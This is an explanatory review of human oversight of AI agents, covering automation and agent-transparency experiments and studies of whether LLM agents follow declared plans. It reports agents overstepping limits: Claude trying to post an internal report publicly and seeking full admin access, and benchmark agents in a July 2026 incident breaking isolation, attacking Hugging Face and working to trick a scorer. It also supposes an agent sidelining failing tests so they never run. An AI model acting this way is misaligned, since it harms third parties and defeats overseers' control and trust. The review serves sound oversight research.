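Some of the difficulty comes from watching a task instead of doing it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people's level of control was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

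Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency, lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback people receive, and concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route can follow along without comparing the alternatives, as she would have to if she were choosing it herself. She finds out how little she has taken in only when the program stops.

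Slow decisions by an overseer are risky because the agent keeps acting in the meantime. If it takes a step every five seconds and she needs 40 seconds to work out what is going on, it takes eight more steps before she acts. She could pause the agent first and then work out what is going on, but only if she has noticed that something is wrong.

Having people keep more of the work involves a trade-off. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at different levels of automation. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, the people who had left that part to it recovered less well. Carrying out actions is also what people most want from a coding agent.

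### Reasonable steps towards a bad result

An agent's means can surprise its overseer even when the goal is clear. Anthropic describes two such incidents from its own offices. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to take a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The check caught the mismatch between the request and the access the role would have granted.

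Anyone who knew the goal in the first case could have predicted that the agent would look for somewhere else to put the report, but probably not that it would treat a public website as a substitute for a private drive. An employee may have thought the need to keep the report inside the company was too obvious to state. In the second case, the administrative role would have let its holder read the bills. An overseer who expected the agent to "set up billing access" would have predicted the goal correctly but badly misjudged the means.

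Anthropic chose these examples for an article promoting the check, so they don't show how often agents behave like this or how often the check misses it. But a person approving one command at a time could easily have let both through, because one uploads a report, the other grants access, and the user had asked for something similar each time. In a trial that Anthropic commissioned, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, so they might well miss an odd destination too.

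As with the declined student meetings, steps may be harmful only in combination. Suppose the coding agent first moves the two failing tests to a separate list for slow tests. The developer approves, since many projects keep such a list. An hour later, the agent changes the release script to run only the main list, to save time, and she approves that too. Each edit is defensible, but together they mean the failing tests will never run before a release. She could have caught this at the second edit if she had remembered the first and asked what the two would do together.

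The opposite mistake is to stop an agent unnecessarily. The developer sees it delete 200 files and interrupts it, then finds that they were temporary files it had created. She loses 15 minutes, but a more serious harm may come later if her inability to predict the agent's plan leads her to weaken its limits. If the agent keeps stopping for her approval and she can't tell which steps matter, she has to read them all. Sooner or later she will look for a way to end the prompts, such as an allow-rule for Python, which takes a few seconds to write. The payroll company Gusto, one of the customers in Anthropic's article, adopted auto mode because this kind of fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the permission checks entirely.

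### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI misjudged both the limits and the plans of AI agents while running tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity benchmark, whose tasks require an agent to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

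Some of these agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, to gather information for the others. An evaluator who believes the agents are isolated from each other will misread individual agents like these, as well as the group. She will assume that each agent is trying to complete its own task, and that one that ruins its chances has made a mistake.

The motive was also easy to get wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who broke into a company that stores datasets during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most people would guess that they were after the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, though the benchmark's developers had not intended this. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They held back from using it because they assumed that the scorer would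 also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check.

The agents therefore spent days on ways to defeat a check that didn't exist, and attacked another company for clues about it. An overseer who knew how the scorer really worked would have been misled by that knowledge, since an agent that also knew could have submitted its answer and stopped. To predict what these agents would do, she needed to know their goal and what they wrongly assumed about the test.

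Knowing the scope of the task wouldn't have helped her much. The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside that scope, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in.

By 10 July most of the messages concerned ways to trick the scorer, and hundreds of agents turned to the attack on the 11th, so there was evidence of their goal at least a day before. But an overseer who believed the agents were isolated had no reason to look for messages, and could not have read them all. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their inquiry was also limited, because they worked at OpenAI for six days, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its safeguards were out of scope. The best evidence they offer of what OpenAI expected is the design of the test, which relied on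 isolation and was meant to score tasks that no agent could complete.

### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

An overseer who understands her agent well at first may lose that understanding. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires. They begin with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare case that the machine can't handle.

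Someone who delegates her work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare alternatives and doubt a result. She spends her time on approvals instead, and because most are routine, she comes to make them quickly and by habit. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An overseer who made the second assumption would not notice the missing date tests.

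Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that training could make careless oversight worse, though they have not measured this effect. Companies often judge an agent by whether users approve of its work, and may train later versions on those approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next overseer even less careful.

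The evidence for the earlier steps is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people lose practice, but much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite about AI is recent self-report or comes from other activities. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising a coding agent. The slogan also conflates delegation with oversight. The developer loses practice in writing code because she delegates it, but overseeing the agent closely might teach her a good deal about it. Sarter and Woods found some evidence for this in their simulator study. All 14 pilots with experience in regular service could program a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, while five of the six newcomers could not. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, so the experienced pilots had learned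 less from working with the automation than one might hope.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that the problem will fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent requires a person to decide whether to authorize an action in the middle of a plan that is already running. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, and that better reasoning has made some models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned. The comparison with search engines does seem weak, but the point about speed is less convincing, since later models may also make fewer of the mistakes that overseers miss.

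Others rely on better explanations, reasoning traces and logs. Mitchell and colleagues agree that overseers need these, but point out that people seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can leave the reader stuck with a first impression. They also note that an interface can't relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving commands all afternoon. The point about fatigue is probably their best reply, because it holds even if the tools are good.

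They also answer the view that well-aligned agents will need no overseers. They write that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences is a doubtful way to achieve it if people prefer fluent, agreeable output to output that makes them think. The July break-in is another reason to doubt that oversight is no longer needed.

As remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, that organisations plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them, and that people regularly do some of the work unaided. A recorded judgement that included a forecast of the agent's next step could serve much the same purpose as a test of projection. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may not like tools that make them work harder, and that measuring how well people oversee agents is a form of workplace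 surveillance.

| Gap in the overseer's knowledge | Typical failure | Warning sign | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overrates the agent's reliability | Misuse: she lets errors through unread | She reads unfamiliar work as quickly as routine work | Success rates for each kind of task |
| She underrates the agent or a monitor | Disuse: she redoes good work or ignores real alarms | She dismisses alarms unread | Alarm settings that allow for how rare the harm is |
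| She believes in a barrier that isn't there | She doesn't watch for the action at all | Broad standing permissions, or activity that the barrier should prevent | A test of the barrier and a plain account of what each rule permits |
| She mistakes the mode or the next step | Surprise and late intervention | Something she expected doesn't happen | A display of the next step and of what would change it |
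| She knows the goal but not the means | She approves a harmless-looking step | A new destination or wider access after a failed step | A comparison of each step with the original request |
| She can't tell routine steps from risky ones | Needless interruption, then a blanket permission | Most of her interruptions turn out to be unnecessary | A forecast of the steps that the job normally requires |
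| She misjudges the goal or the agent's assumptions | She looks for the wrong kind of misconduct | The agent works on how it will be scored instead of on the task | A check that the task is possible, and a search of the records for signs of other goals |

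## Experiments on displays of an agent's plans, reasons and forecasts

If an overseer can't tell what an agent is about to do, the obvious remedy is to show her its plans, reasons and forecasts. The US Army expected soldiers to work with robots, so researchers at the Army Research Laboratory worked out what such a display should contain years before anyone supervised a coding agent. Much of the experimental evidence on these displays comes from this group or builds on its work.

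### Three levels of display

Chen and colleagues named their 2014 model Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. They treat transparency as a quality of the interface, meaning how well it lets a person grasp an agent's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. The model sorts what an interface can show into three levels. On the developer's screen they might look like this:

| Level | What the interface shows | Example for the coding agent |
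|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Goal: get the tests to pass. Two still fail. Next: edit the test configuration. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The new library may need a setting from this file. No access to the customer database. |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | All tests will pass after this edit. Confidence: 95%. |

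The model combines three earlier ideas. Its number of levels comes from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The framework of beliefs, desires and intentions adds what to know about the agent itself: what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has committed to doing. The third idea comes from Lee and See, who held that people base their trust in a machine on its purpose, process and performance. An unmanned vehicle's purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process might involve software that can identify threats only within a certain distance, and its performance might be unreliable on some kinds of terrain.

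Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say that theirs need not, because they are different aspects of the agent that an interface can reveal. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, and can skip the reasoning. That makes sense as advice for choosing what to display, but an operator who skips the reasoning has to take the agent's prediction on trust.

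Chen and colleagues wanted people to accept an agent's suggestions when it is right and reject them when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust. They did not expect transparency to make people trust agents more, since trust should fall if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable. They expected a fuller display to increase workload because there is more to read, although software could offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

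### The agent's forecast and the overseer's

Slides about the SAT model on the US National Academies' website present its levels as questions: (1) What is going on and what is the agent trying to achieve? (2) Why is it doing that? (3) What should the operator expect to happen? These resemble the pilots' three questions, except that the pilots wanted to know what the automation would do next. The SAT model includes that information in level 1, as proposed actions, while level 3 shows what the agent predicts will follow from those actions.

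Endsley's third level, by contrast, is the person's own forecast, and an overseer can see the agent's forecast without forming a good one herself. In the running example, the developer put the chance that her agent would delete the two failing tests at 25%. The level 3 line in the table is a forecast that all tests will pass, which will be true whether the agent adds the right setting or deletes the failing tests. Suppose an agent about to delete the tests would always display this forecast, while one about to add a setting would display it 70% of the time, because the setting might not work. By Bayes' rule, seeing this reassuring forecast should raise her estimate of a deletion from 25% to 32%.

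She might also not read the display, or she might read it and be able to repeat it without knowing what the agent would do if the tests still failed.

This makes projection awkward to measure. If a screen shows that a robot's battery will be low on arrival, and the experimenter asks how full it will be then, a correct answer shows only that the participant can read the screen. The experimenter could cover the screen before asking, or ask about something it doesn't show, such as what the robot would do at a roadblock.

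In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley separates transparency from explainability. Transparency lets a person understand and predict a system while it is working, so it supports situation awareness directly. Explainability provides reasons for the system's actions, usually afterwards, and mainly improves the person's mental model. An explanation of yesterday's run could therefore help the developer forecast today's, but only if the agent behaves similarly on both days.

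Even a forecast about the right thing is hard to display well. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same rise looks fivefold when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. The developer should stop her agent when the chance of misdated invoices exceeds 2.5%. If the percentages were chances of avoiding them, she should stop it at 95% and let it continue at 99%. Chen and colleagues favour ranges and graphics over single numbers, though they acknowledge that the research is far from clear. In an air traffic control study they cite, colours and symbols showing the uncertainty around automated advice worked better than a probability alone, but adding the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy.

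They also advise designers of military displays to show the chance of success instead of failure, because people are worse at handling information about losses. That advice would poorly suit an overseer, who needs the chance of failure to decide whether to step in.

### Choosing between two plans

The IMPACT project, funded by the US Department of Defense, developed software to help one person manage many unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the SAT levels in a simulation of this job. College students defended a base with a mixed group of vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. The student decided whether the recommendation was right by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against messages from patrols and commanders, only some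 of which were relevant.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an experiment in which students judged an agent's recommendations using three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The third also listed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Adding reasons raised the rate at which students accepted correct recommendations by 11%, to 87%. Adding uncertainty brought it to 89%, which was not a reliable improvement. Students trusted the agent more with the third display, which neither slowed them down nor increased the workload they reported.

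The level 3 information in this experiment was mostly a list of the agent's uncertainties. A follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated these from predictions. One display added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first. Another also listed uncertainties, for example that the length of a search was unknown and the agent's plan assumed it would be short. Students again did best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond. They also rated the display with uncertainty as less usable, whereas Mercado's students had rated it as more usable. Bhaskara notes that the first report on the follow-up gave no statistics to show whether the differences in correct acceptances were significant.

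The reasons probably helped because the students could check them. If the agent recommends a vehicle because it is the fastest, and a message has just reported engine trouble, the student knows to question whether it still is. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research programme, gives a similar example, in which an agent plans around three constraints. An operator who can see the constraints may know from an intelligence report that one no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it.

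But the students in these experiments saw the agent's plan on the screen and judged whether it was good. They didn't have to predict what the agent would do. Their position is close to the developer's when her agent shows her a plan summary and waits for approval, but less so when the agent is halfway through a run and has just opened a file.

### Following a robot

Another group of experiments did measure awareness. They used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and chooses its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle.

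Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group's display showed the current state of four of a robot's resources, including its battery and communications, in green, yellow or red. The second group's display also mapped zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might help or harm the robot. The third group's display added the uncertainty of those zones and a second set of icons showing the predicted state of those resources at the end of the route. Over six scenarios, the students answered each of eight questions 18 times.

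The fuller displays did not reliably raise scores. On the four questions used to compare all three groups, average scores were 78% with the simplest display, 78% with the zones and 76% with the predictions. A combined test found a difference among the groups, but follow-up comparisons did not show which groups differed. The second and third groups did not differ on the questions used to compare them.

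The experiment is weak evidence that showing people an agent's predictions doesn't help them predict, because none of the eight questions plainly asked for a forecast. Students had to say which resources were green, when the robot's status had last changed, or how many hazard zones they could see. The icons that only the third group had were little help in answering these questions.

An awareness score can also easily reflect what is on the screen. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, students with the simplest display scored 31%, while the second and third groups, which could see the hazard zones, scored 86% and 79%. The first group could not have known the answer, so the correct response for them would have been "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left such questions out when comparing all three groups.

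Boyce and colleagues also asked participants which parts of the display they had found useful. In the third group, 12 of the 15 students named the current status icons and none named the predictions. Perhaps the predictions were badly designed, or the students saw no need for them in a task that never required a forecast. The researchers suggest that people with a lot of information relied on the basic information. They treat the results as those of a pilot study because the groups were small.

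*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports a later experiment that is more favourable to displays. Each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order, while watching the surroundings for threats. The first showed basic information, the second added the main reason for the robot's behaviour, the third predictions and the fourth uncertainty. The experimenters tested awareness with questions in the style of Endsley's freeze technique.

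According to the 2018 review, participants predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's own predictions than with either simpler display. They also understood its reasoning better than when the display showed its reasons without its predictions. The display made no difference to their perception of basic facts, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effects were modest, and the display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

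The gain in prediction is hard to interpret. The third version showed the robot's expected resource use and arrival time, so if the questions concerned those quantities, participants could have read off answers that they had to work out with the simpler displays. The gain in comprehension is more interesting, because the second version had already shown participants the main reason. Seeing what the robot expected to happen apparently helped them understand why it was acting that way. If so, the three kinds of information may support one another in a person's understanding, even when the screen shows them separately.

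### When an extra detail made people complacent

A third series of experiments tested whether people would catch an agent's mistakes. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city with help from an agent called RoboLeader. Over three half-hour missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones because messages from their commander sometimes contained newer information than the agent had. They also had to answer the commander's questions and watch several video feeds for threats.

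One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The last group saw the reason and how long ago the report had come in (for example, one hour). When a participant accepted a wrong suggestion, Wright counted it as a sign of complacency.

Giving the reason reduced complacency and improved route choices without slowing people down or adding to their workload. People who were also shown the age of the report behaved much like those who had seen no reason. Wright had picked this detail because a designer might well include it, but a user might not know what to do with it. A participant who saw an hour-old report of fog was left to wonder whether her decision should depend on the fog lasting that long, though the agent's recommendation didn't.

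The groups that accepted more wrong suggestions also reported more trust in the agent. A company that chose between displays by surveying users about trust could therefore pick the one where users make more mistakes.

In a second experiment, Wright gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the current one. Seeing the agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. Seeing the report's age seemed to encourage complacency again, and people decided faster when they saw it. Considering the extra detail should have taken them longer, so the shorter times suggest that they stopped weighing the evidence and went along with the agent.

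In the second experiment, people who had scored low on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to automation performed better than high scorers only when they could see the agent's reasons.

Wright included questions about projection among those the commander asked. They were meant to measure how well people could judge the convoy's future safety, which depends on fog and enemy activity as well as on the agent. Someone could forecast the dangers on a route well and still not know which route RoboLeader would suggest next. In the second experiment, access to the agent's reasons did not improve situation awareness.

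### What the reviews found

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency, including the IMPACT and squad robot experiments and an early report by Wright. Seeing an agent's reasons generally improved performance. Further information sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference, and in two of the studies did harm. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely. From 1,714 search results they arrived at 17 experimental studies, about half of them military.

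The evidence that transparency improves performance is strongest where people accept or reject an agent's proposals. In three such studies, people judged proposals more accurately when the display was more transparent. Results were weaker where people only monitored the agent. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, also found that transparency helped people use automation more accurately, and that letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than fixing it.

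Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, with mixed results. In one study, people steered a robot that announced what it saw and did, for instance that it was turning left because there was an obstacle on the right. When the robot added that it was doing this to avoid a collision, which most people could have worked out already, their awareness did not improve. An agent's forecast is useful to an overseer only if it differs from what she would have expected or settles something she was unsure about.

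A study of licensed nuclear operators by Skraaning and Jamieson, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe, also suggests that reasons matter. Operators reported better awareness when spoken messages covered both which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages covered only what had failed.

Workload was less of a problem than Chen and colleagues had feared. Only two studies found an increase. In one, eye-tracking showed that people looked at a fuller display for longer, and in the other, participants seem to have experienced the extra reading as physical effort. The rest found no change or a reduction. Findings on trust are less consistent. Bhaskara points out that trust rose in Mercado's study only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in a squad robot experiment it rose when the display included the agent's reasons, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

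At most nine of the 17 studies measured projection, since the others did not measure awareness at all. The true number is probably lower, because some of the nine used questionnaires in which people rate their own awareness. One study used both a questionnaire and the freeze technique, and found a benefit only with the freeze technique. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness instead of the awareness itself.

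The studies also varied in quality. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. An earlier review that van de Merwe and colleagues summarise concluded that attempts to validate the transparency models were largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers disagreed about what belonged at each level. The 2018 review calls the SAT model effective, which seems fair for judging proposals, but there is little evidence that the model helps people foresee an agent's behaviour.

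### From vehicles to open-ended agents

Van de Merwe and colleagues ended their search in January 2021, before people were delegating work to language-model agents, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The analogy is reasonably good for some findings. People checking a coding agent's proposal, like those checking a vehicle plan, need reasons they can compare with something they know independently. An unexplained detail may also tempt a developer to defer to the agent. If her display showed that the agent had last read the configuration file 40 steps ago, she might be as unsure what to make of that as Wright's participants were about the hour-old fog.

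The numbers are less likely to apply to the coding agent. Mercado's students chose between two plans, and the few factors that mattered fitted on a wheel. The coding agent's next command could be almost anything its permissions allow, and nobody has a complete list of the factors that will decide it. A designer can still draw a wheel, but it will leave out any factor the designer didn't think of.

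Errors were also unusually common in Wright's experiments. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong a third of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If one in a thousand steps by a coding agent is harmful, the developer will see hundreds of harmless steps, each with a plausible reason, before one she should stop.

The pace is different too. RoboLeader made a suggestion roughly every five minutes and waited for an answer. An agent that takes a step every five seconds takes 60 steps in that time. No one could read three levels of information about each one, so a designer would have to summarise many steps at once or pick out a few. These experiments offer little guidance on how to do either.

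Skraaning and Jamieson's last experiment may most closely resemble supervising a modern agent. They gave operators an agent that started up an entire nuclear plant by itself, rather than automation for single components. Some operators had extra screens showing the agent's current step, its past actions and any alerts. These screens did not improve awareness or success at the task, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked the system's information less often. With simpler automation, the same researchers had found that transparency sped up responses and improved detection. The operators with extra screens probably watched the agent's account of the plant instead of the plant itself. A developer who follows her agent's progress panel could make the same mistake and never look at the list of tests.

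Forecasts also go out of date. The 2018 review uses the example of a vehicle heading to a tree to show how an agent's plan, reasons and predictions depend on one another. If the vehicle meets an obstruction, its prediction changes, and it may need another plan. A vehicle might replan a few times in a mission, but a coding agent can change course after any test run, so a forecast displayed at the start may be wrong within a minute.

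For such an agent, the most useful line on a display might be a conditional one, such as "If the two tests still fail after this edit, take them off the list." The developer could learn something from it about how the agent chooses its next step, which she couldn't learn from a prediction that all tests will pass. She could then stop the agent before it touched the list, or change its instructions. The experiments on vehicles didn't test such displays, and one would help her only if the agent then did what it had declared.

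## How far agents carry out the plans they declare

Suppose the developer's agent had shown her a plan summary before it started: install the new library, run the tests, fix the code behind each failure, and run the tests again. The summary doesn't mention the configuration file, so if the agent sticks to the plan, it will leave the list of tests alone and she has no reason to interrupt it. But if it follows the plan only loosely, she can learn very little from the summary about its next edit.

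### Why a written plan doesn't settle the next step

In most agents, the plan is just more text in the model's context. The model chooses each action afresh from that context, and the surrounding program doesn't check the agent's tool calls against the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "advisory" in *From Plan to Action* and suggest several reasons why agents stray from it.

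One reason agents depart from their declared plans is that the context fills with other text. By the fortieth step, four lines of plan may share it with thousands of lines of code, error messages and working notes, and language models often make poor use of material that comes early in a long context. A message that two tests still fail, by contrast, comes at the end and bears directly on what to do next.

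Training also gives a model habits that can outweigh the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions of bug-fixing agents, one model, Devstral-small, still went through mostly the same stages in the same order. Two others, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly just read some code and edited it. An agent that follows a plan may therefore be doing what it would have done without one. This is harmless when the plan matches the agent's habits, but the two are more likely to differ on unusual jobs, where an overseer most needs the agent to follow the plan. The written plan may also differ from any plan encoded in the model's internal activations.

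Text in the context has some influence on what an agent does. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. A coding agent acted outside the user's request in 17% of runs without a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in none when the prompt ended with one. A plan probably works in much the same way, by making some actions more likely and others less.

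### Scoring how closely a run follows a plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories, complete records of an agent's runs. The agent used one of four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small) to fix real bugs from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Its instructions supplied a plan with four phases: navigate the code to find the problem, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch by testing again. An agent might follow a plan it wrote itself more closely, because that plan would suit its habits, so these results don't transfer directly to plan summaries.

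Besides this standard plan, the researchers tried seven other settings: giving no plan, leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a closing summary, putting patching before reproduction, and repeating the standard plan every five steps.

A program labelled each action with its phase. Three scores then compared the phases in the run with those in the plan, and a geometric mean combined them:

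coverage = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ planned phases

order = largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ all phases that occur in the plan or the run

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

In one run, for example, the agent wrote and ran tests in steps 1 to 4, before it had looked at the code. It navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, first tried to patch it at step 8, and began validating at step 10. All four phases occur, so coverage is 1, and nothing else occurs, so fidelity is 1. Listed in the planned order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list has three numbers (such as 1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. Compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91, even though the agent did not fix the bug.

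Despite the score of 0.91, an overseer who used the plan to predict this run would have been wrong about each of the first four steps. In another run, the agent went straight from reading the code to patching it, and submitted the patch without running any tests. That run scores 1/2 for both coverage and order, and 0.63 for compliance. The overseer would probably care much more about the missing tests than the difference between 0.91 and 0.63 reflects.

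Some departures from the plan also don't lower the scores at all. Order depends only on when each phase first occurs, so an agent that validates its patch, edits the code again and submits it without another test can still score a perfect 1. Fidelity depends on which kinds of action occur, regardless of how often they occur or what harm they do. If an agent completes all four phases in order and adds one other kind of action, its fidelity is 4/5 and its compliance 0.93, whether the added action is running some old tests or deleting the customer records. The developer's agent could do everything in the standard plan, then take the two failing tests off the list, and still score at least 0.93.

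These measures are reasonable for comparing thousands of runs, as Liu and colleagues intended, but an overseer who saw only the score would not know which of her expectations had failed. Liu and colleagues also advise against trying to maximise compliance.

### What happened when plans met habits

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways, so an overseer who had learned to predict one of them would have to start again with another. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or took them out of order. Devstral-small consistently went through the phases in order but added other actions. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

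When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway, and its order score fell to about 0.75 even in runs that succeeded. When the plan left reproduction out, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced the bug. Both departures were probably sensible, since a test that reproduces the bug helps an agent find it. But someone who rewrote the plan to change the agent's behaviour would have changed it less than they expected.

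Repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left that of the other models about the same, though all four models fixed more bugs. Crowding may therefore explain some of DeepSeek-V3's departures, but it seems a weaker explanation for the rest. Average compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but this comparison used only 31 of the harder bugs.

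*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) used the same scores to test LivePlan, a system that watches an agent during the run and offers advice. LivePlan raised compliance, mainly because agents completed more phases and took them in the intended order. It also recommended some useful actions that the fidelity formula penalises because they are outside the plan, such as extra tests of the patch.

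An agent can also follow a plan too faithfully. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed when they had no plan but failed to fix when they had one. The plan included reproducing the bug, so the agents wrote a test for it, but the test was incorrect and they kept changing the code to satisfy it. An overseer would want the agent to give up the plan at that point and tell her.

### Plans that agents write themselves

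Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied a situation closer to the developer's. A model chose how to organise its work, wrote a plan, and carried out the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based program checked whether the agent had carried out all the declared steps in the declared order. It ignored steps that didn't correspond to any action and allowed extra actions between the declared steps.

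The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that kept the declared order | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household chores | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0% |
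| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma kept the declared order in only 12% of its bug-fixing runs. Some figures for the longest plans also rest on few runs.

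Agents were much less likely to carry out longer plans as declared. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 carried out every step in order for 73% of its shortest plans, but for only 6% of those with more than ten steps. A single missed step fails the check, so longer plans could fail more often even if the agent was just as careful with each step. If an agent has an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its place, it will complete a five-step plan 33% of the time, a ten-step plan 11% of the time and a twelve-step plan 7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are roughly in line with this. On ALFWorld, Gemma fell from 50% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of six or seven, which is too steep a drop for this explanation alone.

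With an agent like DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web, a plan summary might be a fair guide to whether a given step will happen but a poor guide to the run as a whole. A run that passes the check can still contain actions the overseer didn't expect, because the check allows any number of extra actions.

An agent can stall partway through a plan without switching to a different one. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had declared two possible ways to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the bin. It found the tomato and heated it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. After 20 actions it was examining the tomato and still hadn't gone to the bin.

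It can be hard to tell whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappas with each of them were similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and an overseer watching a run as it happens is unlikely to judge it more reliably than people who had the whole record.

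### Making a program carry out the plan

Oota and colleagues also tested agents in which a program controls the order of the work. The program stores the plan as a data structure and gives the model one part at a time. The model decides how to do each part but can't switch to a different one.

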